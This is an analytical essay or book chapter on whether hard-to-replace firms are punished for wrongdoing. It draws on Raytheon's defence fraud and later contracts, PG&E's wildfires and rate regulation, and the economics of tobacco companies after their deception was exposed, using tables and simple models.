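Large contractors may be punished lightly because they have influence. They hire former officials and can afford to lobby, and agencies may prefer to make an example of a smaller firm. Or agencies may spare them because nobody else makes what they sell, so even an official who wanted to drop the firm would keep buying from it.

The top-100 ranking can't separate these explanations, because a firm that sells the government billions of dollars of weapons is usually both influential and hard to replace. Looking at firms with only one of these advantages would be more informative. If influence protects firms, a large supplier of fuel or office cleaning should also get off lightly. If being hard to replace protects them, so should an obscure firm that is the only maker of a submarine valve.

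Contractors that should be easier to replace also seem to be barred rarely, though the evidence is limited. From 2014 to 2019 the Labor Department barred violators from new contracts in only 2% of the cases where it found lawbreaking on federal service contracts, according to the Center for American Progress Action. These cases involved unpaid wages, not fraud, and many were probably minor. But most services have more than one possible supplier, so a lack of alternatives is unlikely to be the only reason bans are rare. Agencies may also lack the staff to pursue them. In the 1980s the Pentagon's inspector general, Joseph Sherick, complained that the government was "outmatched by the defense contractors".

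Letting an independent official decide whether to stop buying from a contractor might reduce the contractor's influence, but the armed forces would still need its missiles.

### Do fines prevent repeat fraud?

If agencies keep buying from contractors that defraud them, fines have to be the main deterrent. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, keeps a database of contractors' misconduct since 1995. The table shows figures that McLaughlin and Rowe took from the database in 2019 for seven large defence contractors.

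| Contractor | Defense contracts, 2018 | Cases since 1995 | Penalties since 1995 | Penalties as a share of 2018 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $40.6 billion | 86 | $768 million | 1.9% |
| Boeing | $29.8 billion | 70 | $1,459 million | 4.9% |
| Raytheon | $18.8 billion | 28 | $490 million | 2.6% |
| General Dynamics | $17.5 billion | 23 | $280 million | 1.6% |
| Northrop Grumman | $12.0 billion | 46 | $920 million | 7.7% |
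| BAE Systems | $6.9 billion | 23 | $596 million | 8.7% |
| United Technologies | $6.3 billion | 24 | $772 million | 12.2% |

For the ten largest contractors together, 24 years of penalties came to 4.8% of a single year's contracts. If their contracts had been that large every year, the penalties would have averaged 0.2% of them. (McLaughlin and Rowe describe all these cases as fraud, but some probably aren't. Only six of L-3's 15 entries in the database, for example, concerned contract fraud.)

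Fines this small could still deter fraud if they were large compared with what the fraud brought in. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover triple its losses. A contractor that overcharges by $100 million and would pay $300 million if caught has a reason to stay honest when the chance of being caught is above one in three. If it can usually settle for double the losses, the chance has to be above one in two.

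McLaughlin and Rowe found little or no relationship between the size of the fines contractors had paid and their likelihood of committing fraud later. They collected 511 cases from 1995 to 2018, involving 96 contractors and $13.5 billion in fines, and tested the relationship using data for 2012–2017. They estimated that a $100 million fine was associated with a 3-percentage-point rise in the chance of fraud a year later and a 1-point fall two years later, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

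The analysis has problems that make this weak evidence. Fraud occurred in 213 of the 1,021 yearly records, or 21%, but the summary statistics give an average of 78%. That is close to the share of records without fraud, so the variable may have been coded in reverse. Using data from the previous year should also have removed each firm's first year, but only one record disappeared, so some firms may have been assigned another firm's fines. Even without these problems, the timing would be hard to get right, because a fine can come three to five years after the fraud. McLaughlin and Rowe's failure to find that fines work therefore doesn't show that fines are ineffective.

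### Raytheon's fraud and the contracts that followed

In October 2024 Raytheon, a missile maker owned by RTX, admitted to defrauding the Defense Department and bribing a foreign official, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*. Its employees gave false information while negotiating two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one for operating a radar, which caused the Defense Department to overpay by more than $111 million. Raytheon also admitted to withholding its true costs on other weapons contracts and billing the same costs twice. Between about 2012 and 2016 it bribed a senior Qatari air force official through sham subcontracts, and it hid the bribes from the State Department.

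Having no competitors made the pricing fraud easier. A firm that pads its price is likely to lose the contract if others are bidding. When there is only one possible supplier, the government relies on a 1962 law that requires the supplier to disclose its real costs, and a supplier that lies about them can charge more without being underbid.

RTX paid $964 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to *Note 17* of its annual report for 2025. That is less than four days of RTX's sales a year later. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept its promises, which included accepting an independent monitor. The Justice Department also sent Raytheon's admissions to defence officials so that a committee of federal agencies could choose which agency would consider a ban. The same annual report, filed in February 2026, mentions no decision to suspend or debar RTX.

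The government went on buying. Five months after the settlements, the Defense Logistics Agency's *PATRIOT Missile & RTX Technologies, Inc. Systems & Production Support IDIQ* (2025) announced plans for a long-term contract without competition. It gave as its reason that RTX was the "sole developer with the necessary expertise, capability and proficiency". RTX won the contract that August, with a term of 20 years and a ceiling of $50 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Aug. 1, 2025* (2025). (This contract sets general terms for later orders, so RTX may receive much less.)

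Larger commitments followed in 2026, when Raytheon won four missile contracts worth up to $74.3 billion in less than eight weeks. In August the Navy announced a $22.9 billion contract for Tomahawk missiles (U.S. Navy, 2026). Another contract, worth up to $20.7 billion, is meant to nearly double AMRAAM production (Scanlon, 2026). In October, amid concerns about stockpiles, the Navy awarded Raytheon up to $24.4 billion for SM-6 missiles (Stone, 2026). The fourth contract is worth up to $6.3 billion and covers SM-3 IB interceptors (Seapower Magazine, 2026).

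Congress hadn't yet funded these deals, according to Stone, so some of the money may never arrive. Wars in the Middle East had also used up American missiles, and the Pentagon was ordering more from other firms too, including $58.6 billion of Patriot interceptors from Lockheed Martin. Raytheon might have won more orders, or better terms, without the scandal. But there's little sign that the government bought fewer missiles because of it, so φ was probably close to zero for this part of RTX's business.

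### Bans and compliance agreements

Banning Raytheon in 2026 would have cut off the navy's supply of new Tomahawks and SM-6s while it was trying to refill its stocks. Even in peacetime, a ban can cost the buyer more than the fraud does. Suppose a sole supplier overcharges by $100 million a year, and setting up a second supplier would cost $5 billion. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future overcharges are worth $900 million today, so putting up with them is cheaper. The supplier can do the same calculation, so it has little reason to fear a ban. A second supplier would be worth the money only if it also brought other benefits, such as lower prices or a spare factory in wartime.

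Agencies' milder remedy, switching to fixed-price contracts, wouldn't have solved the problem at Raytheon, because if a supplier lies about its costs during the negotiation, the fixed price will also be too high.

Prosecutors and agencies often use compliance agreements instead, in which a firm promises to improve its controls and accepts outside supervision. They hope this will make the firm honest without depriving the government of its products. These agreements have not always worked. In 2013, Raytheon settled export violations with the State Department and agreed to hire an independent compliance officer to oversee the four-year agreement. It was bribing the Qatari official at the same time, according to RTX's *Form 8-K* (2024). The Justice Department concluded that Boeing, too, broke the compliance promises it made after the 737 MAX crashes.

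We can't tell from two failures how often such agreements fail, because agreements that work rarely make the news. Counting later violations can also mislead, because a firm that starts checking properly can look worse than one that doesn't check. In August 2024, for example, RTX agreed to a $200 million penalty for export violations that it had reported itself, many of which it had found while absorbing a company it had bought. The fairest test would compare supervised firms with similar unsupervised ones, but there may be no firm similar to a sole supplier.

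Supervision can also start late. The new monitor had still not started work in February 2026, 16 months after Raytheon's settlements and six months after RTX won the $50 billion contract.

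## What punishes a utility that has no competitor?

A household in Oakland can't pay for a second set of power lines the way the US government could pay for a second missile maker if it wanted one badly enough. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies about 5.2 million households in the northern two-thirds of California, and they can't choose another network. California accepts this monopoly because running two sets of lines down every street would waste money. In return, the state's Public Utilities Commission decides what PG&E can charge.

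Since 2010, explosions and fires involving PG&E's equipment have killed about 120 people, and the company has twice been convicted of felonies. It now has slightly more electricity accounts than it did in 2017, when it had 5.4 million.

### How a regulated monopoly earns its profit

In simplified form, the commission sets rates so that PG&E can collect

R = O + D + rB

where

- R is its revenue for the year;
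- O is its approved operating costs, such as wages and tree-trimming;
- D is depreciation, the part of its equipment's original cost charged to that year;
- B is the rate base, the value of equipment not yet written off;
- r is the return the commission allows lenders and shareholders to earn on B.

If O is $5 billion, D is $2 billion, B is $40 billion and r is 7.5%, then R is $10 billion. If customers buy a tenth less electricity, the poles and wires still cost the same, so the commission has to raise the price of each unit by about 11% to bring in the same $10 billion. The remaining customers pay for the lost sales. This keeps the leaving share (φ) in the honesty condition near zero even if some customers leave, unless prices rise so much that many others follow.

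The commission can still hurt shareholders by lowering r or refusing to approve a cost.

### From San Bruno to the Dixie Fire

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. A federal jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and its five-year probation began the following January (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). The state utilities commission had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty.

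PG&E's power lines then started a series of wildfires. On 8 November 2018, hardware on a poorly maintained transmission line failed in a strong wind and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million, less than two hours of its revenue.

The fires continued. The Kincade Fire destroyed 374 buildings in 2019, and the Zogg Fire killed four people in 2020. In 2021 the Dixie Fire, the second-largest in California's history, burned 963,309 acres. Local prosecutors brought or considered charges over all three, but PG&E settled with them in 2022 and 2023 without another conviction.

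### Why shareholders lost most of their money

Under a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility can owe compensation for property that its lines burn even if it wasn't negligent. According to *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*, a note to PG&E's accounts for 2025, the courts reason that everyone who benefits from the grid should share the losses, and that a utility can spread them by raising its rates. But the state's utilities commission doesn't have to allow the increase. In late 2017 it refused to let another utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007, and after that shareholders couldn't count on customers to pay.

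PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, citing more than $30 billion in potential fire liabilities, according to Yahoo Finance's *Bankrupt PG&E reaches $13.5 bln settlement with California wildfire victims*. It kept supplying power while it negotiated, and left bankruptcy in July 2020 after agreeing to pay $25.5 billion to victims, insurers and local governments. That was about 70% of what the company's stock was worth in September 2017, roughly $36 billion. On paper, liability cost the company as much as a leaving share of 0.7 would have, although hardly any customers had left.

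PG&E's shares fell from about $70 in September 2017 to below $4 in October 2019, and had recovered to only about $16 by the end of 2025. The company has done much better than its old shareholders. It lost about $16 billion from 2018 to 2020, but earned $2.5 billion in 2024, compared with $1.7 billion in 2017. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $749 million, according to dpa-AFX's *PG&E Corp. Reports Fall In Q3 Income* (2026), or $0.34 a share (PG&E, 2026). That implies about 2.2 billion shares, up from roughly half a billion in 2017. At $16 a share, the company is worth about as much as it was before the fires, but the same number of shares now represents less than a quarter of the stake it did then.

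PG&E funded its $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims half in cash and half in stock, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*. The Fire Victim Trust, which handles the claims, received nearly 478 million new shares, more than a fifth of the company. The shares needed to reach about $14 for the trust to be worth $13.5 billion, but they were trading at around $10 in 2021, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. That left the trust about $2 billion short. While the trust held the shares, any new penalty that lowered PG&E's share price would also have reduced the victims' compensation.

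The trust sold its last shares in December 2023, after the price had recovered, but it has paid $13.96 billion of the $19.57 billion it awarded (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). The final payment in October 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire, brought each victim's total to 71.25% of their award.

Customers have also paid, through higher rates. PG&E's rates have risen 69% in a decade, and nearly a quarter of its customers are behind on their bills, according to *PG&E posts $2.6 billion in profits as it seeks 30% rate hike* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Affordable Energy Campaign. Fires are only one reason for the increase. In November 2026 the commission unanimously approved another rate increase of $456 million, or about $6 a month for the average household, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Regulators Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike Despite Consumer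 Concerns* (2026).

### The wildfire fund

The threat of bankruptcy worried California's government as well as shareholders, so in 2019 the state set up a fund of about $21 billion to cover a utility's wildfire claims above $1 billion. Utility customers and shareholders finance it equally. If the commission later finds that the utility acted imprudently, the utility must repay the fund, up to a cap. The commission starts by presuming that a utility with a state safety certificate acted prudently, and PG&E received a certificate after its probation ended.

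The Dixie Fire shows how much this can protect shareholders from liability. By the end of 2025, PG&E estimated the claims at $2.15 billion or more. It expected to recover $521 million from insurance, $1.15 billion from the fund and $632 million from customers. The total, $2.3 billion, is slightly more than the estimated claims, presumably because PG&E also expects to recover related costs. If it recovers these amounts, the fire will cost shareholders little beyond their contributions to the fund, which they would owe anyway.

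PG&E has asked the commission to approve its costs for the Dixie and Kincade fires, but it might not recover all of them. State fire investigators concluded that a brief inspection should have revealed decay in the tree that fell on its line. PG&E says its staff acted reasonably. It was still correcting its evidence in August 2026 (PG&E, *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery*, 2026).

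A fund that pays for damage gives shareholders less reason to prevent it. The argument for having one anyway is that bankruptcy is a poor way to punish a utility. Serizawa (2025), who heads the state office that represents ratepayers, points out that bankruptcy does not lower rates or reduce the risk of fire.

The California Wildfire Fund (2025) warned that claims from the January 2025 Eaton Fire, which burned part of Los Angeles County, could exhaust its money if Southern California Edison, the local utility, turned out to be liable. That September the legislature agreed to an $18 billion extension of the fund, split equally between customers and shareholders, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Customers will pay their charge until 2045 (Greenberg Traurig, *California Enacts New Electric Transmission Financing Programs*, 2025).

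Burying a power line adds to B in the rate formula, so PG&E's fires created work on which its shareholders could earn a return. The same law limits this by stopping the large utilities from earning a shareholders' return on another $6 billion of fire-safety investment, according to the California State Senate (2025). If shareholders would have financed half of that $6 billion and earned 10%, together they lose about $300 million a year.

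### Partial exits

Most of PG&E's electricity customers no longer buy their power from the company. Local public bodies called community choice aggregators buy it for them, and PG&E delivers it. This costs PG&E's shareholders little, because they earn their return on the wires and PG&E charges no markup on the power it buys. Customers who switch also pay a charge for the power contracts PG&E signed on their behalf.

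Rooftop solar goes further, since it reduces how much a household takes from the grid. But the household still needs PG&E at night unless it buys enough batteries to disconnect completely. In 2023 California also cut new solar owners' earnings from surplus power by about three-quarters. The usual argument for the cut was that solar owners were leaving their neighbours to pay for the grid, as happens under the rate formula when customers leave.

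San Francisco wants to leave PG&E as a whole city by buying the company's local grid. PG&E turned down $2.5 billion in 2019. In October 2026 it told the commission that a takeover would cost $22.5 billion, according to KQED's *San Francisco’s Breakup With PG&E Could Cost $22.5 Billion, Utility Tells State*. PG&E's total includes $13.9 billion for the assets, $7.6 billion for damage to the rest of its business and $1 billion to separate the two systems. The city's estimate was about $3.4 billion, which PG&E says covers only the market value of the assets. The switching cost would be about $27,000 per resident on PG&E's figure and $4,100 on the city's. The city attorney replied that San Francisco had suffered 40 large blackouts since a huge one the previous December.

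The commission will set the price. Losing San Francisco will punish PG&E's shareholders only if that price is less than the business is worth to PG&E, because a price equal to that value would give them now what they would have earned later.

Customers can also voice their complaints through state politics. California's governor appoints the state's utility commissioners, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to curb utility costs, according to Canary Media's *Why are California regulators rubber-stamping utility rate hikes?*. Commissioner Darcie Houck suggested examining how closely utilities' pay follows their performance, according to DiGangi (2026) in *California PUC to revise general rate case plan around transparency goals*.

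### Five years under a federal judge

PG&E's five-year probation gave William Alsup, a federal judge, unusual power over a company that its customers couldn't leave. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022), Alsup wrote, "We have tried hard to rehabilitate PG&E," but "I must acknowledge failure." During the probation, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people.

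After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed that PG&E turn off lines near dangerous trees before windstorms. The company objected that customers depended on their power, and Alsup did not order it. PG&E then adopted a similar programme itself. In the autumn of 2019 it cut off more than two million people, and despite severe storms, none of its local distribution lines started a fire. (A larger transmission line started the Kincade Fire.)

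Customers complained about the blackouts, and PG&E changed its criteria so that it would turn off fewer lines. The next year a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire. Customer voice changed the company's behavior, but as with New York's emissions tests, the customers wanted something that put other people at risk.

Alsup blamed decades of neglected tree-trimming and PG&E's reliance on contractors, and made the company hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own. By the end of the probation, he thought PG&E should be split in two, with one utility for the areas most prone to fire. But a judge in a criminal case can't redesign an industry, and the law limited probation to five years.

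PG&E began probation with a huge backlog of trees and might have done even worse unsupervised, so the number of deaths doesn't show that probation had no effect. Adjusted for dangerous weather, its rate of ignitions in high-threat areas fell steadily from 2017 to 2022, according to the *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) by Filsinger Energy Partners, which now monitors PG&E's safety for the state.

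### Has PG&E become safer?

The table gives yearly averages calculated from the monitor's data, which come mostly from PG&E. The years 2017–2021 roughly match the probation.

| Period | All ignitions | Ignitions in high-threat areas that spread more than a metre | Fires of 100 acres or more in those areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 667 | 126 | 1.5 |
| 2017–2021 | 1,008 | 149 | 4.8 |
| 2022–2024 | 932 | 82 | 1.3 |
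| 2025 | 879 | 58 | 0 |

PG&E's equipment still starts more fires than it did a decade ago, but it starts far fewer in the areas where fires are most dangerous. From 2023 to 2025, its fires injured nobody and destroyed no buildings. Mild weather helped in 2025, and the weather-adjusted rate has stayed near its low since 2022, with little further improvement.

PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) attributes the recent decline mainly to cutting the power, through shutoffs before storms and "fast-trip" settings that turn off a faulty line within a tenth of a second. PG&E introduced these settings in July 2021, while the Dixie Fire was burning. Filsinger Energy Partners estimated that the settings reduced ignitions by 65%.

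PG&E's efforts to prevent fires have left customers without power for longer. Not counting the worst days, the average customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025, which puts PG&E in the bottom quarter of American utilities. A company with rivals might have lost customers over these blackouts, so in this respect PG&E's monopoly may have made it easier to prevent fires.

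Permanent repairs are slower. PG&E buried 334 miles of line in 2025, and at that rate its 10,000-mile programme would take 30 years. The monitor describes one fire that began at a badly installed clamp. PG&E had recorded the fault in 2021 and was supposed to fix it by June 2022, but inspectors checked it again in each of the next three years and left it unrepaired. PG&E spent about $43,000 of the $6.9 million approved for replacing old substation batteries in 2023–2024, but spent twice the approved amount on emergency substation repairs.

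Failing PG&E poles caused 2,903 outages in 2025, up from 823 in 2020, but started only six fires, compared with 80 in 2018. The monitor is still investigating why, but one would expect this pattern if PG&E had become better at turning off broken equipment than at keeping it from breaking.

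## Why did tobacco companies survive the loss of public trust?

A household in San Francisco has only one power network, but a smoker can switch among dozens of cigarette brands for free. Quitting is harder. In a 2022 US government survey, about two-thirds of smokers wanted to quit and about half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded. Addiction is therefore a switching cost that applies to giving up the product, not to changing sellers. Someone who gives up Marlboro in disgust will probably keep smoking, and most other brands come from companies that told the same lies.

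### From secret memos to a federal ruling

In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were quoting documents that a paralegal had copied at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug" and said selling it was the company's business. Lawsuits by Minnesota and other states later forced the industry to release millions more pages.

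The number of smokers suing Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, rose from about 185 at the end of 1996 to 510 two years later. In February 1999 a California jury awarded one of them $51.5 million, though courts later reduced the award. The states also sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. Together the settlements required the industry to pay more than $8 billion a year from 2000, with no end date. The 1998 agreement also banned cartoons and billboards in cigarette advertising and closed the industry's lobbying and research bodies.

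In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking for nearly 50 years. An earlier appeals court decision prevented her from granting the $14.5 billion the government wanted, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She ordered the companies to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar" and to publish corrections (UPI, 2006). The corrections reached newspapers and television only in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *10 appalling tobacco facts*).

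Smokers hardly reacted to the ruling. Philip Morris's parent company, by then renamed Altria, reported that its American business had 50.1% of retail cigarette sales in the last quarter of 2006, compared with 50.0% a year earlier (Altria, 2007).

The obvious alternative for smokers who wanted to punish the deception was Liggett, a small cigarette maker that had left the conspiracy in 1997 and helped investigators. Kessler exempted it from her orders for that reason. But CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that she put its market share at only 2.4%. Even that share may be due more to price than to candour, because the 1998 settlement let Liggett sell a certain number of cigarettes without making payments.

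Smokers may also have learned little new about cigarettes from the documents, which revealed more about the companies. American packs had carried health warnings since 1966.

### How profit held up as sales fell

Each company's settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes it ships, so they work much like a tax on each pack. The industry sold about 23 billion packs in 1998, and its payments for 2000, including lawyers' fees, could come to $10.1 billion, or 44 cents a pack. Philip Morris raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a pack in the month of the settlement. Its main rivals had to make the same payments and raised their prices too. Smokers, whom the industry had deceived, couldn't avoid the increase by switching to another big brand, so they ended up paying most of the penalty.

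Companies can pass on such costs because smokers are not very sensitive to price. The usual estimate for rich countries is that a 10% price increase cuts cigarette sales by about 4%, with most estimates between 3% and 5%. The effect may be twice as large in the long run, as more people quit or never start. Suppose a pack sells for $8 and the manufacturer makes $2.50 on it. If the price rises by 80 cents and the manufacturer keeps all of it, profit per pack rises to $3.30, and total profit rises by 27% even after a 4% drop in sales.

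The 1998 increase raised the price of a pack by about a fifth, so sales should have fallen by about 8%. CNN Money's *Philip Morris 3Q in line* (1999) reports that Philip Morris's American volume fell 10.6% in the third quarter of 1999. The whole company's operating earnings for the first nine months of that year still rose slightly.

The table shows Philip Morris's American cigarette business over a longer period. The 1998 profit excludes one-off charges for the settlements and staff departures, and the 2024 figure includes a small cigar business.

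| Year | Cigarettes shipped | Operating profit | Profit per pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 227.6 billion | $5.2 billion | $0.46 |
| 2006 | 183.4 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.52 |
| 2024 | 68.6 billion | About $11 billion | About $3.20 |

Consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998 and 2024, so profit grew by only about a tenth in real terms, even as the company lost 70% of its volume. The pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026, when Altria's cigarette volume fell by an estimated 4% while higher prices added 4.4%, according to AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings* (2026). Its operating margin on cigarettes and cigars was 64.5%.

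Smokers do leave a brand over price. In 1993 Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack because so many smokers were switching to cheaper cigarettes. The big manufacturers spent a record $15.15 billion on advertising and promotion in 2003, according to CSP Daily News, five years after agreeing to limits on their advertising. By 2022 the total had fallen to $8.01 billion, of which 71.7% went to price discounts through retailers, according to the CDC. Cigarette makers therefore lose customers when they charge too much, but not when they deceive the public.

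### Why did shunned shares do so well?

A dollar invested in Philip Morris at the end of 1925 had grown to $2.65 million by the end of 2023, the highest return among 29,078 American stocks. These figures come from a study by the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder, the abstract of which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Which U.S. Stocks Generated the Highest Long-Term Returns?* (2024). By the end of 2025, the dollar had grown to $4.4 million.

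The century-long return is poor evidence that lost trust cost shareholders nothing, because most of those years came before the documents became public. In 1999, the year after the settlement, the shares lost more than half their value. The next spring, chief executive Geoffrey Bible told shareholders that the stock had "not reflected" the strength of the business (Just Food, 2000).

Tobacco shares have nevertheless done well as a group, as have shares in other disreputable industries. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar firms, such as makers of food and soft drinks. From 1926 to 2006, the "sin" stocks returned about 2.5 percentage points more a year after adjusting for risk, according to NYU Stern's summary, *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*.

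One explanation is that respectable investors refuse to hold tobacco shares, which makes them cheap. Suppose a company pays a dividend of $5 a share forever. If investors want a return of 8%, the share is worth $62.50. If many investors refuse to own it and the rest want 10.5%, it is worth $47.62. Investors who own the share when opinion turns lose 24%, and later buyers earn an extra 2.5 percentage points a year. On this account, high returns are a sign that a bad reputation did lower the company's share price. Hong and Kacperczyk found that pension funds, which have to worry about appearances, held fewer sin stocks than hedge funds and mutual funds did.

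They also thought that investors might want extra return for the risk of lawsuits. If the lawsuits turn out less ruinous than feared, the shares do better still. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later argued that neither explanation is needed. Sin companies tend to be very profitable and to invest cautiously, and shares in companies with those traits have done well whatever the companies sell. These explanations are hard to separate, partly because addiction itself helps make tobacco profitable.

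Even if investors shun tobacco companies, the punishment is weak because the companies seldom need to sell new shares. Altria has enough spare cash to buy back its own shares. In 2026 it expanded its buyback programme by $1 billion and raised its dividend for the 61st time in 57 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). A low share price lets it buy back more of the company for the same money.

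### People who never started

The fall in smoking is the best evidence that tobacco companies suffered for their conduct. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 25% in 1997 and 11% in 2023. In Britain the rate fell from 46% in 1974 to about 12% in 2023. American manufacturers sold around 460 billion cigarettes in 1998. The FTC's *2022 Cigarette Report* gives 173.5 billion for 2022, a fall of 62%.

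Higher prices, from taxes as well as the settlement, caused much of this decline in sales. After inflation, the American price of a pack roughly doubled over those 24 years. At the usual estimate of price sensitivity, that increase would reduce sales by about 24%, or by 43% if the long-run effect is twice as strong. In either case, smoking bans, advertising limits, e-cigarettes and changed attitudes would still account for a good deal of the decline.

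The change was greatest among people who weren't yet addicted. In 1997, 36% of American high-school students had smoked in the past month, and by 2021 fewer than 4% had. Teenagers are more sensitive to price than adults, and many now vape instead, so distrust of the industry doesn't explain the whole decline.

The loss of public trust probably contributed to the decline in smoking. From 2000, a foundation financed by the 1998 tobacco settlement ran the "truth" campaign, which told teenagers how tobacco companies had lied to people like them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country where the advertisements ran more and less often. Smoking among students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002, and they attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. The advertisements also showed what smoking does to people, so some of the effect may have been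 unrelated to the companies' reputation.

Failing to attract new customers can cost a company a lot even if every existing customer stays. Suppose a twentieth of smokers quit or die each year and nobody replaces them. With a discount factor of 0.9 and unchanged prices, the company's future profit is worth about a third less than if sales had held steady, so the leaving share (φ) is about 0.34. This loss is much larger than what a typical scandal seems to cost a bank. But it arrives so slowly that few executives would feel it, and tobacco companies have made up for it by charging the remaining smokers more.

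Lost reputation may also have hurt the companies through voters, who can raise a tax without giving anything up. California is a useful test because it puts cigarette taxes to a public vote. Its voters approved an extra 25 cents a pack in 1988, years before the documents came out, and another 50 cents in November 1998, by a narrow margin. In November 2006, three months after Kessler's ruling, they rejected an increase of $2.60 after the industry spent more than $60 million opposing it. They approved an increase of $2 in 2016. A hated industry is easier to tax, but these votes don't follow the scandals closely, and campaign spending could still do a good deal to protect the industry.

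### New brands and a new settlement

Products that don't burn now bring in a larger share of tobacco companies' revenue. Philip Morris International, which separated from Altria in 2008 and sells Marlboro outside the United States, makes IQOS, a device that heats tobacco, and owns ZYN, a brand of nicotine pouches placed under the lip. These "smoke-free" products brought in 41% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025). Smoke-free volume rose 16.6%, while cigarette volume fell 3.2%. In the United States, manufacturers' sales of pouches and similar products without tobacco rose from $452.8 million in 2020 to $1.06 billion in 2022, the FTC reports.

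A new brand can protect a company from its past because customers may not connect the brand with the company. Philip Morris International acquired ZYN in 2022 by buying Swedish Match, and the ZYN name doesn't suggest any link to Marlboro. But buyers may also have judged ZYN on its merits. American regulators concluded in 2025 that it exposes users to far fewer harmful substances than cigarettes do, and many of its users already smoked or used other tobacco.

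A new brand can also fail. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2018. Juul soon faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny over its popularity with teenagers, and by the end of 2022 Altria valued the stake at $250 million.

Tobacco companies still face old liabilities. In 2019 a Quebec appeals court held three companies liable for up to C$13.6 billion, and all three sought protection from their creditors (Lexpert, *Imperial Tobacco Canada achieves landmark $32.5B tobacco litigation settlement through CCAA*). The C$32.5 billion settlement that followed took effect in 2025. Provincial and territorial governments receive C$24.7 billion of it, according to So (2025), *Health groups highlight gaps in $32.5 billion settlement agreement with tobacco companies*. Eligible victims receive between C$14,400 and C$100,000, Insurance Portal reports.

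In exchange, the companies are free of all such claims in Canada. According to Claims Journal (2025), Philip Morris International's Canadian affiliate could keep C$750 million of its cash, and British American Tobacco, which owns one of the companies, said the settlement would not change its 2025 forecast. However, Philip Morris International wrote down its investment in the Canadian affiliate by $511 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga's *Marlboro Maker Philip Morris Says Smoke-Free Growth Will More Than Offset Cigarette* (2026).

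Much of the Canadian settlement money will come from the tobacco companies' future profits, so governments that want people to stop smoking will receive that part only if enough people continue. PG&E's fire victims similarly depended on the company's financial success while their trust held its shares.

### Addiction compared with dominance

Like Facebook and Equifax, the tobacco companies kept earning money from people who thought badly of them. But Philip Morris kept its customers because they were addicted, not because it had half the market. Customers of the smaller Liggett were just as addicted, and breaking up Philip Morris wouldn't have ended anyone's addiction.

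Addiction also holds only people who have already started smoking, whereas someone who moves to San Francisco needs PG&E from the first day, and someone who takes out a first loan will probably get a file at Equifax. A teenager who has read about the tobacco industry can refuse a first cigarette and lose almost nothing. Over a generation, a bad reputation can therefore shrink a tobacco company's customer base in a way that it can't shrink a utility's.

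Governments can also restrict tobacco more freely. Limits on Boeing's production made airlines wait longer for jets, and barring Raytheon would have left the navy short of missiles. Making cigarettes scarcer or more expensive is hard on people who can't quit, especially poor ones, but it doesn't stop any essential service. The industry comes closest to being indispensable as a source of tax and settlement money.

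## Do prosecutors, regulators and boards make up for customers who cannot leave?

American prosecutors became especially wary of damaging large companies after 2002, when a criminal case helped to destroy the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

### What prosecutors learned from Arthur Andersen

Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large American companies, had Enron as a client. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began investigating Enron in 2001, people at Andersen urged colleagues to destroy their Enron records quickly. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, which summarises an account by the law professor Samuel Buell, reports that Andersen refused to plead guilty. Prosecutors then offered a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), in which they file charges but don't seek a conviction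 as long as the firm keeps its promises. Andersen refused that too and demanded that the government clear it completely, so the case went to trial.

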